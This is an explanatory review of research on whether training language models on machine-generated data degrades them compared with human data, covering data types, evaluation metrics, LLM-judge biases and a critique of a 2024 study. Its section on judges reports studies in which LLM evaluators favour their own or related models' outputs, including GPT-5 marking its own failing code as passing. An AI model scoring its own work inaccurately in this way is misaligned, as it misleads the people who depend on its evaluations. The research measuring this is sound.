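# Does training language models on LLM-generated data degrade performance relative to human data?

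## What is generated training data, and what counts as degradation?

Generated training data are texts, answers or labels that a language model produces and developers then use to train another model, or the same one again. Most papers call them synthetic data, but they do not all define the term the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for any data that algorithms or simulations create to imitate real-world data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, uses it only for the output of another AI system. Human data are those that people produce, such as web pages, answers from paid crowdworkers and questions typed into a chatbot.

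Generated training data have become common within a few years. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe began with roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by humans, while the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, mostly from other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion generated tokens in the text for the first stage of training alone. Much of this growth is due to price. Lambert says a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Whether the cheaper data also make models worse depends on the type of data, which in turn depends on the stage of training.

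### Pretraining: the example is a document

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model until those probabilities fit an enormous body of text. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

loss = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually follows, so a pretraining example is a document with no separate question, answer or score. The K2 Team views each document as a small dataset in which every token is the label for the text before it. On this view, a generated page containing "2 + 2 = 5" has one wrong label among many right ones, so the team left most of its generated maths solutions unchecked. The reasoning is sound for scattered mistakes, but weaker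 for a mistake that the generator makes in the same way every time, because the next model can learn the repeated mistake as a pattern.

One way to generate a document is to rewrite an existing one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a web page that sells an intercooler (a part that cools the air going into an engine) for old Porsche 911s. A small model, prompted to rewrite the page in the style of Wikipedia, removed clutter such as the opening navigation links and the words "More Views", kept the technical figures, and added a closing recommendation that the seller never wrote. A different prompt turned the same page into questions and answers, with some errors. One answer described the stock unit's cooling area as 100% larger than that of the stock unit itself. One question was about where to install the bolts, a misreading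 of the seller's phrase "Bolts in stock location", which means that the part bolts on where the old one sat.

The alternative to rewriting is to generate text from a topic alone. Kang and colleagues had the generator outline a ten-chapter textbook on the theme of a web page, such as the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, then write each chapter from the outline without access to the page. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), which proposed rewriting as a pretraining method, explains that writing from scratch requires a knowledgeable generator and prompts varied enough to keep it from repeating the same article, while a much smaller model can rewrite web pages because they supply both the facts and the variety.

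### Supervised fine-tuning: the example is an instruction with its answer

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than replying to it. It may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web (the example is Lambert's). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on pairs of instructions and answers, such as that first question with "The capital of France is Paris." Some examples span several conversational turns. Developers wrap each turn in special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

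Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer. The model therefore learns to produce text like the answers, while the instructions only determine which requests it practises answering. Training on expert answers to dull machine-written questions is thus very different from training on dull machine-written answers, even if experts wrote the questions.

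Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, describe how they generated some of the question-and-answer pairs for a family of Polish models. Annotators listed topics and wrote a series of subject prompts for each. A language model expanded every prompt into a question, which was then put into another prompt to generate the answer. The paper also gives an example of a slightly flawed generated answer. The instruction is to write to a professor in Polish and ask for an appointment. The e-mail makes the request politely, but it opens with the hope that the message finds the professor in good health, an English formula that sounds odd in Polish. This is an artefact, a systematic feature of generated data that matching human data lack.

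### Preference training: the example is a comparison

SFT shows the model one answer to imitate, while preference training shows it two and marks one as better. For example, a user might write that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise a few times and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. Lambert uses these replies to illustrate a difference in style. Labelling the warmer one as better would make them a preference pair. The label only ranks the two replies against each other, so both may be excellent or both wrong.

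Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. The standard version turns a difference in scores into a probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss. If the two responses score equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

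A developer can get the label from a model by showing it the prompt and both responses and asking which is better. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the request also includes written principles for the model to apply. Sometimes no judge is needed, because the prompts determine which response is preferred. For example, Lambert asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and then for a goldfish poem without that rule. For the first prompt, the poem that follows the rule is the chosen response and the other is the rejected one.

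These stages are a simplification. The K2 Team adds a "mid-training" stage on more carefully selected documents. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, developers building models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training and instead reward the model's own attempts at tasks with checkable outcomes.

### "Generated" is a matter of parts

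An instruction pair has two parts and a preference pair has four, and each can have a different origin.

| Training example | Prompt | Response or responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker writes a question and answers it | Human | Human | None |
| User's real question, answered by a chatbot | Human | Model | None |
| Pęzik and colleagues' generated pairs | Model, from human topics | Model | None |
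| Annotator talks to a model and picks the better reply | Human | Model | Human |
| Goldfish poems | Human | Model | Follows from the set-up |
| Model compares two existing model responses | Human | Model | Model |

Human preference data thus very often consists of human labels on machine-written text. A study that replaces human preferences with generated ones may change only the labels. Human labels don't have to come from paid annotators; *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, mentions upvotes on Reddit comments as a source.

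Instruction data can also be hard to classify as human or generated. Pęzik and colleagues sort theirs into organic (written by people), converted (built by template from existing annotated corpora) and synthetic, and they allow for hybrids. Their organic data include more than 3,500 dialogues in which annotators conversed with early versions of the models, then checked and corrected the replies. These dialogues could equally be classed as generated data with human editing. The converted examples are neither clearly human nor clearly generated, since a script assembled them. Chatbots also influence human-written data, because people who write example answers now have to learn the style that users expect of a chatbot. Even the web, the standard source of human data, contains a growing amount of machine-written text.

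### The scores

Four measures recur in this literature. Validation loss is the pretraining loss averaged per token over text the model did not train on, and perplexity is its exponential. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both measures depend on which text the researchers held out.

F1 measures performance on tasks such as classification, where a model must find the right items. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's picks that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that it picked). For example, if a dataset has sixteen negative reviews and a model flags ten reviews as negative, eight of them correctly, the model's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

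Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers compare responses. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats a reference response, which may come from a person or another model. People can do the judging, but it is far cheaper to use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick a winner or give a score. The prompt for MT-Bench, a widely used test, allows the judge to declare a tie and instructs it to ignore the order and length of the two answers, though the judge may still be influenced by them.

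### Four claims under one word

"Degradation" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one is routinely taken as evidence for the rest.

The mildest claim is that generated data differ from human data. Testing this requires no training, only two matched collections of text and a way to compare them, such as word frequencies, error counts or readers' judgements. The K2 Team, for instance, measures variety with a compression program, because repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. Such differences are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that generated data are worse for training. The rewritten intercooler page differs from the original partly because it lost its navigation links, and removing them was the purpose of the rewrite.

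A stronger claim is that a model trained on generated data scores lower on some test. Showing this requires two models that differ only in the origin of their training data, and a test that neither has seen. The result applies only to that test. A model trained on generated data can have a higher validation loss than one trained on human data and still answer questions more accurately, so calling it "worse" is ambiguous unless the measure is named.

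Another claim is that the model's output is less varied. Correctness scores can miss this entirely, since a model that gives everyone the same good answer does well on them. To show a drop in variety, researchers need to sample many responses from each model, using the same prompts and sampling settings, and measure how much the responses differ. Repetitive training data make less varied output more likely but don't demonstrate it. A related problem is that a model can get worse on rare cases while its average loss barely changes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish population risk, the expected loss over all real data, from tail risk, the expected loss on rare cases.

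The claim that quality falls over successive generations needs a different kind of experiment. In recursive training, researchers train a model f₀ on human data D₀, sample new data D₁ from it, use D₁ to train f₁, sample D₂ from f₁, and so on. They have to measure every model in the chain, because the claim is about a trend, and state what happens to the older data at each step. Under replacement, f₁ is trained only on D₁, whereas under accumulation it is trained on D₀ and D₁ together.

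Most developers who use generated data instead train one model on the output of an existing generator and stop, which is single-round training. A deficit after one round might grow, stay the same size or vanish if the process were repeated, and we can't tell which from a single round. Recursive results are also a poor guide to single-round training, where the generator is often a stronger model than the student and its answers can contain much that the student doesn't yet know. In recursive experiments, each model typically learns from its predecessor, a model of the same size and design, and no new information enters the chain unless someone adds human data or filters the samples.

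Decline under recursive training is usually called model collapse, a term for which Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions across 28 papers. If the loss on human text rises for five generations of models and then levels off, the models have collapsed under a definition that counts any increase over training on human data, but not under one that requires the loss to grow without bound.

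## How can models trained on generated and human data be compared fairly?

To compare generated data with human data, researchers choose two training sets, a test and a score before they see any results. Each choice can favour one type of data.

### What is held equal

The simplest rule is to give both models the same number of examples, but examples differ in length. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists several human preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which averages 180 tokens per example, and HelpSteer3, which averages 1,052. Ten thousand examples would thus contain 1.8 million tokens in the first and 10.5 million in the second. If a chatbot writes longer answers than crowdworkers do, matching by count gives the model trained on generated data more text to learn from.

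Matching the datasets by token count removes that advantage, and it is the natural choice in pretraining, where the compute required grows with the number of tokens. In fine-tuning, though, if the generated answers are twice as long as the human ones, the generated set will cover about half as many questions.

A third option is to spend the same amount of money on each kind of data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30 and a generated one between one and two cents. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human pairs or about 98,000 generated pairs for general helpfulness. A generated example could therefore be much less useful than a human one and still be the better purchase, so comparisons using equal numbers of examples and comparisons using equal budgets can give different results.

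The price of generated data also depends on how developers make it. Banerjee and colleagues had a model vote 32 times on each pair to get a stable label, and these votes cost $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on their helpfulness set. A single vote per pair would have made the data about 95% cheaper, presumably with noisier labels.

If humans and an LLM answer the same prompts, any difference between the models trained on their answers must come from the answers. This is the cleanest design for studying answers, but it can't reveal a weakness in machine-written prompts, such as a narrow range of topics. A study of fully generated datasets has to let the prompts differ, so researchers can't tell whether the prompts or the answers caused any worse performance.

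### Which human data serve as the baseline

When a model rewrote the intercooler advertisement described earlier, it removed the navigation links, which an ordinary filter could also have done. Comparing rewritten pages with raw ones therefore counts the benefit of cleaning as a benefit of generation. A fairer baseline is the best filtered text that a developer could have used instead. Similarly, generated answers are easier to favor in a comparison with hurried crowdworkers' answers than with experts' answers.

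Banerjee and colleagues show how much the choice of human baseline can affect a comparison. One of their human datasets, SHP, infers preferences from Reddit votes, counting a comment as better than another if it got a higher score despite being posted later. Models trained on SHP performed worse than the untrained model in all three model families they tested. With HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistant responses under written guidelines, results improved steadily as the budget grew. A study that used only SHP might have concluded that human preferences are harmful. The team suspects that votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments are a poor model for an assistant's tone.

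### Where the test comes from

Validation loss favors the model whose training data more closely resembles the test set. If researchers compute it on held-out pages from the same web crawl as the human training data, the model trained on that data has already been exposed to the crawl's typical typos, menus and phrasing. A model trained on cleaner LLM-generated rewrites has not, so its loss is higher on those features. On held-out rewrites, the advantage is reversed. Neither test shows which model has learned more, so it is better to report both and add a test from a third source.

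Win rates have a similar problem, because the reference responses may come from the same source as one of the training sets. Banerjee and colleagues took their helpfulness prompts and references from Anthropic's held-out data. Models trained on HelpSteer3 still did better than models trained on Anthropic's training set, which this choice would be expected to favour. A shared source is therefore a risk to check for, but good data from elsewhere can outweigh the advantage it gives.

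Even simple counts can mean different things for the two models. Banerjee and colleagues tracked how often responses stopped before the end of a sentence. In models trained on generated data, win rate fell as this rate rose. Models trained on human summaries from Reddit also seemed to stop early, but those responses didn't lose more often, because the people who wrote the summaries often left out the final full stop.

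### ROUGE: scoring by shared words

The easiest way to score an open-ended answer is to count how many words it shares with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Each has precision, recall and F1 versions.

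Suppose the question is how a book opens, and the reference answer is "We begin with a prologue." In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences repeatedly, and Llama 3.1 8B turned this sentence into "The story commences with a prologue." The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of that rephrasing and two invented answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
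|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story commences with a prologue | Yes | 3 | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.55 |
| An introduction comes first | Yes | 0 | 0/4 | 0/5 | 0 |
| We end with a prologue | No | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |

ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can get the best score. Such accidents may average out over thousands of answers, but a bias toward the wording of the references does not. If people wrote the references, a model trained on similar people's answers has learned their wording and gets credit for it. A lower ROUGE score for the model trained on generated data may only mean that it phrases things differently. This caveat applies to the ROUGE results of the 2024 study in the next section.

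### What LLM judges favour

An LLM judge can see that two differently worded answers mean the same. However, its verdict also depends on things other than quality.

The order of the responses can bias an LLM judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased one should pick the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeated runs alone wouldn't have exposed Qwen's bias, because its verdicts were nearly identical each time.

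Older open models can be much more sensitive to the order of the responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four such families and found that 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order changed. Random error alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks the response it favours with probability p each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%.

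The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, but this loses some information. When *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied the rule to pairs in which one response was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal, correct verdicts turned into ties and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% to 62%.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they tried only one set of judging instructions. Soumik built pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to zero and Claude Sonnet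 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. The two findings are compatible, because in ordinary pairs a longer answer can be better or worse for many reasons, which may hide a preference for padding.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of five judges strongly favoured markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. That is a wide gap, though the human sample is tiny. Chatbots use markdown far more than most people do, so this bias is likely to favour models trained on generated answers.

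### Do judges favour their own output?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models rated their own texts above others that human annotators considered equally good. This self-preference was stronger the better a model was at recognising its own text.

Later work suggests that LLM judges' preference for their own answers is smaller than it first seemed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions that the judge had got wrong. They measured how often it voted for its own wrong answer, then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer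 and measured again. The votes were mostly similar, which suggests that the judge was unsure about hard questions rather than favouring its own answers. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured with the methods of four earlier papers, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind evaluation, but labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score regardless of who wrote it.

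A preference for related models has held up better. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge scored its own output. For each family's responses, the team compared the support from a judge of the same family with the support from the other judges. Support from the related judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher, and the quality of the responses can't explain the difference because both groups judged the same ones. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned higher probabilities to text from their own family, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

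### Preference leakage

If judges favour familiar text, they may also favour a student model that has learned to write like them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The Mistral and Qwen models were base models that had not been through instruction tuning, which might have exposed them to other chatbots' answers. The three generators then judged the students against each other on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

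On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each rated their own student higher. GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, but 36.8% when Gemini judged the same responses.

Li and colleagues turn this into a preference leakage score. For each student, they take its win rate when its own generator is the judge, subtract its average win rate under the two judges, and divide by that average. For GPT-4o's student this is (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95, or 19.9%. For Gemini's student it is 16.9%, and the mean of the two is 18.4%. The score is relative, but for evenly matched students it is close to the difference in win rate between the two judges, which is 18.3 points here.

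Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The team then varied how the judge and generator were related, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and generator | Average leakage score |
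|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the type of training, falling to 5.2% when the generators only labelled preference pairs for DPO. Mixing human-written answers into the fine-tuning data lowered the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which the bias vanished. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on subjective ones.

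The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses when asked, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Surface features are a better explanation, because a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style.

Li and colleagues compared models trained on data from different LLMs, but never compared a model trained on generated data with one trained on human data. In such a comparison, a judge related to the LLM that generated the data should favour the model trained on it, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. Their leakage score also can't detect a bias that both judges share, because it measures only disagreement between them. If all current judges like the way chatbots write, they would all favour generated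 data over human data and the leakage score would still be zero.

It can also be hard to establish that a judge is unrelated to the models used to make the training data. Banerjee and colleagues generated data with a Tülu 3 model, labelled them with a Qwen model and evaluated the results with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which rules out the most direct kind of leakage. But the Tülu 3 recipe relies mostly on other models' answers, so a generator's family name doesn't fully show which models influenced it.

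### How far other forms of scoring help

Human ratings avoid preference leakage in the strict sense, because no model related to the generator does the judging, but they are noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors rated the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries, and the LLM judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. A study with few raters may therefore miss a real difference between two models.

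An LLM judge can be much less reliable on close calls than its percentage agreement with people suggests, though researchers often cite that figure in the judge's defense. Norman and colleagues' judges matched human verdicts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to the correction for chance, but with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would still give a κ of about 0.77. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, and κ appears to include them, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

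When a program can check the answers, no judge is needed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass specific tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, so the ratio is based on a small number of them, but running the code would have avoided them. Checking by program suits maths and programming, but it can't show whether an e-mail is tactful.

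Panels of judges from different families dilute the bias of any one member. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without removing it. The improvement is limited because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

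where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For nine judges from seven families φ was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Most of Kohli's tests concerned whether one sentence follows from another, but a preference benchmark gave almost the same figure. A panel can therefore offset one judge's fondness for its own student, but it is little help against a liking for markdown that most of its members have.

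### Measuring diversity

To put a number on how varied a model's responses are, researchers use measures such as these:

- **Distinct-n** is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Low values mean repetition.
- **Self-BLEU** adapts BLEU, a translation score based on the n-grams that a text shares with reference texts. Each response is scored with the model's other responses as references, so here high values mean repetition.
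- **Embedding dispersion** uses a separate model to turn each response into a vector, such that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between the vectors is the measure of variety.

The first two measure only wording. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, Llama ended up alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue." Of the 12 words in these sentences, 8 are distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.67, which suggests variety although the content never changes. Embedding dispersion should be low here, but it may miss a model that opens every reply with the same phrase, because the replies still differ in topic.

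Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so samples should be the same length. Sampling settings also affect diversity. Geng and colleagues got far fewer different paraphrases from the same models when they always took the most probable token than when they sampled at random.

Average benchmark scores can completely hide a loss of diversity. A model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores the same on average as a model that always solves half of the problems and never the rest. Given ten attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.9% of them at least once, while the second still solves 50%. A benchmark average can also hide losses on rare topics. If these make up 5% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 20%, the overall score drops by only two points, and a slight improvement on common topics can offset that.

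### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Did the researchers match examples, tokens, money or prompts, and does their conclusion stick to that?
- Would a competent developer have chosen these human data?
- Who wrote the test questions and the reference answers?
- If the score depends on wording, does a score that doesn't depend on it agree?
- Is the judge related to the generator, including through the data on which either was trained?
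- Did the judge see both orders, and does the result survive a control for length and formatting?
- If the claim is about diversity, how many responses per prompt did the researchers sample, and with what settings?
- Did they train each model more than once, and is the gap larger than the difference between runs?

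## Where does the claim of degraded performance come from?

The claim that generated data degrade models across several kinds of data comes from *Under the Surface*, a January 2024 paper by Das, de Langis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They concluded that models trained on generated instructions, free-form text and preferences are "at risk for degraded performance" compared with models trained on matching human data. They added that the deficits appear to be tied to artefacts. In the list of main findings at the front of the paper, they omit "at risk" and report decreased performance.

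Das and colleagues call the differences between generated and human data "first-order effects", and the differences between systems trained on them "second-order effects". They looked for first-order effects in five types of data: the three in the claim, plus labels for classification tasks and simulated conversations between AI agents. They mostly used public datasets that other groups had built, which let them study a wide range of data but gave them little control over how the human and generated versions of each dataset differed.

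### Labels and simulated conversations

For the labels, the team used four datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as sentiment or offensiveness. They prompted five chat models to answer as a crowdworker from a diverse population would. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the majority's label most often and the minority's least often. The models' labels also varied less than people's. For example, four annotators labeled a tweet about an old dog having to learn new tricks as 2, 3, 2 and 3, while all five model labels were 1.

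Das and colleagues then trained a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. Its predictions were concentrated on the most common labels even more than the training labels were, which the researchers interpreted as training amplifying a bias. An experiment in their appendix suggests that shuffling the labels caused part of this effect. When they sorted each text's labels from lowest to highest before training, instead of shuffling them, the predictions were less skewed on two of the datasets. With shuffled labels, every output learns the same task and tends to pick the most common answer, which would happen with human labels too.

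The simulations also had problems. In about 3% of the conversations in one dataset, an agent took over the other agent's role. In another dataset, GPT-4 Turbo found digressions in 66 of 200 conversations about logic puzzles. The agents reached the right answer in 53.0% of those conversations and 72.4% of the rest. Das and colleagues describe human digressions as more useful, but the "human-like" conversations in their comparison were also generated, and GPT-4 had classed them as resembling human dialogue. The team trained no models on simulated conversations, so the claim of degraded performance is not based on these problems.

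### Instructions: errors in the data

The team annotated 800 generated examples, 200 from each of four datasets: Unnatural Instructions, Self-Instruct, Cleaned Alpaca and GPT-4-LLM. Each example has an instruction, often an input to apply it to, and an output. The annotators used four error labels:

- **Incomprehensible instruction:** the task is to describe the figure in a photo, but there is no photo.
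- **Inconsistent input:** the task is to find sentences that refute a statement, but the input contains only one passage and nothing to compare it with.
- **Inconsistent output:** the task is to list neighbouring countries, one per line, and the output for Canada and the United States is "(a)".
- **Incorrect output:** the task is to judge whether a scene is possible, and the output denies that keys could sit on top of a car while their owners swim.

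Errors were more common in closed tasks, which have a specific right answer, than in open ones such as creative writing. Das and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will learn to give a wrong answer rather than admit uncertainty, and they report that no output acknowledged uncertainty about the answer. Two of their own examples seem to contradict that report. The output for the missing photo is an apology for being unable to view images, and the output for the missing sentences is an explanation that no answer is possible.

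A bigger problem is the lack of a matching error rate for human-written instructions. Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions reported error rates near 50% in their own data, which is high. But crowdworkers make mistakes too, and without a human figure we can't tell how much of the error rate comes from generation.

### Instructions: the training experiment

To test the effect on models, the team fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets. Self-Instruct and Cleaned Alpaca are LLM-generated, while Dolly and Supernatural Instructions are human-written. They repeated this with three random samples of each dataset and averaged the results.

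They tested the models on 1,000 examples from FLAN 2021, a collection of structured language tasks, and on Instructions in the Wild, a collection of users' instructions. They scored the answers using ROUGE F1 and the cosine similarity between vectors representing the model's answer and the reference answer. Higher is better for both.

| Training data | Origin | FLAN: ROUGE | FLAN: similarity | In the Wild: ROUGE | In the Wild: similarity |
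|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Human | 0.139 | 0.339 | 0.085 | 0.424 |
| Supernatural Instructions | Human | 0.081 | 0.229 | 0.048 | 0.281 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Generated | 0.121 | 0.304 | 0.191 | 0.638 |
| Self-Instruct | Generated | 0.051 | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.244 |

Das and colleagues write that both human datasets, Dolly and Supernatural Instructions, scored above both generated datasets, Cleaned Alpaca and Self-Instruct. This does not match their table. On FLAN, Supernatural Instructions scores well below Cleaned Alpaca on both measures. On Instructions in the Wild, Cleaned Alpaca beats every other dataset by a wide margin, with more than twice Dolly's ROUGE score, and Self-Instruct has a higher ROUGE score than Supernatural Instructions. In the table's caption, they more accurately describe Dolly as having the better result on FLAN and Cleaned Alpaca as having the best on Instructions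 in the Wild.

A weaker version of the claim holds on FLAN, where the two human datasets average 0.110 on ROUGE and the two generated ones average 0.086. But the gap between the generated datasets, Cleaned Alpaca and Self-Instruct, is 0.070, nearly three times as large, so the choice of generated dataset mattered more than whether the data were generated. On Instructions in the Wild, the generated datasets average higher, at 0.130 compared with 0.067 for the human ones, so someone who ran only this test would have concluded that generated instructions are better.

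That conclusion would be shaky too, because both scores depend on the reference answers. Many FLAN tasks need only a word or two. If the reference is "no" and a model answers "No, the hotel is far from town", its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.25 even if the answer is right, so a model that has learned to write full sentences scores poorly. Das and colleagues class Instructions in the Wild as human-written but don't state who wrote the answers to the users' prompts. If a chatbot did, models tuned on chatbot answers had an advantage because their wording was closer to the references.

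It is not even certain which generated dataset produced the best result, because Das and colleagues say in their appendix that they tuned on GPT-4-LLM, not Cleaned Alpaca, alongside Self-Instruct.

The team also checked 50 of the FLAN test examples by hand and found significantly more hallucinations, or invented content, after training on generated data. This is better evidence of a deficit than the ROUGE scores because a reader can disregard differences in wording. However, the team gives no counts and doesn't mention whether the readers knew which model wrote each answer.

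### Instructions: corrupting half the answers

In a further experiment, Das and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from Dolly, Supernatural Instructions and Cleaned Alpaca and deliberately made half of the answers wrong. A script swapped "True" for "False", changed multiple-choice answers and replaced numbers with random ones, while GPT-4 rewrote free-text answers so they no longer fit the instruction. The model trained on the corrupted Supernatural Instructions did worse than the one trained on the clean version. In their written findings, they report a drop only for this dataset.

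It is plausible that errors can hurt, but the experiment is weak evidence for the claim about generated data. Supernatural Instructions is a human dataset, so the experiment shows that wrong answers do damage regardless of who supplied the originals. The error rate was also extreme. In a yes-or-no task, flipping half of the answers leaves labels that carry no information. With four options, a model could still learn, because the right answer would appear half the time and each wrong one about 17% of the time. Natural errors in generated data are often different, such as an instruction that nobody could follow, and these may be less harmful than confident wrong answers.

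The team could have tested whether errors caused a deficit by correcting the mistakes in a generated dataset and training on it again. If the corrected version had then performed as well as human data, errors would have been the likely cause.

### Preferences: what the labels disagree about

For preferences, Das and colleagues used two datasets in which people and language models had judged the same pairs. One is P2C, which Kim, Shin and Kang (2023) built for *Prefer to Classify*, a method of improving text classifiers. It has 5,000 pairs of sentences, mostly from reviews, each with a judgement of which sentence is more positive, negative or neutral. The other is CoBBLEr, from *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which found that most models show cognitive biases when they judge text. It has 50 questions with answers from 15 models, which makes 105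 pairs of answers per question and 5,250 in all.

Das and colleagues found that the language models relied on obvious cues more than people did. In P2C they counted words associated with emotions such as joy or anger, and GPT-3, unlike people, tended to choose the sentence with the stronger words. In CoBBLEr they used a program that estimates whether one text follows from another. GPT-4's choices correlated with these estimates at 0.07, ChatGPT's at 0.06 and people's at 0.03. These correlations are all tiny, though the difference between models and people was clearer for pairs with very unequal estimates.

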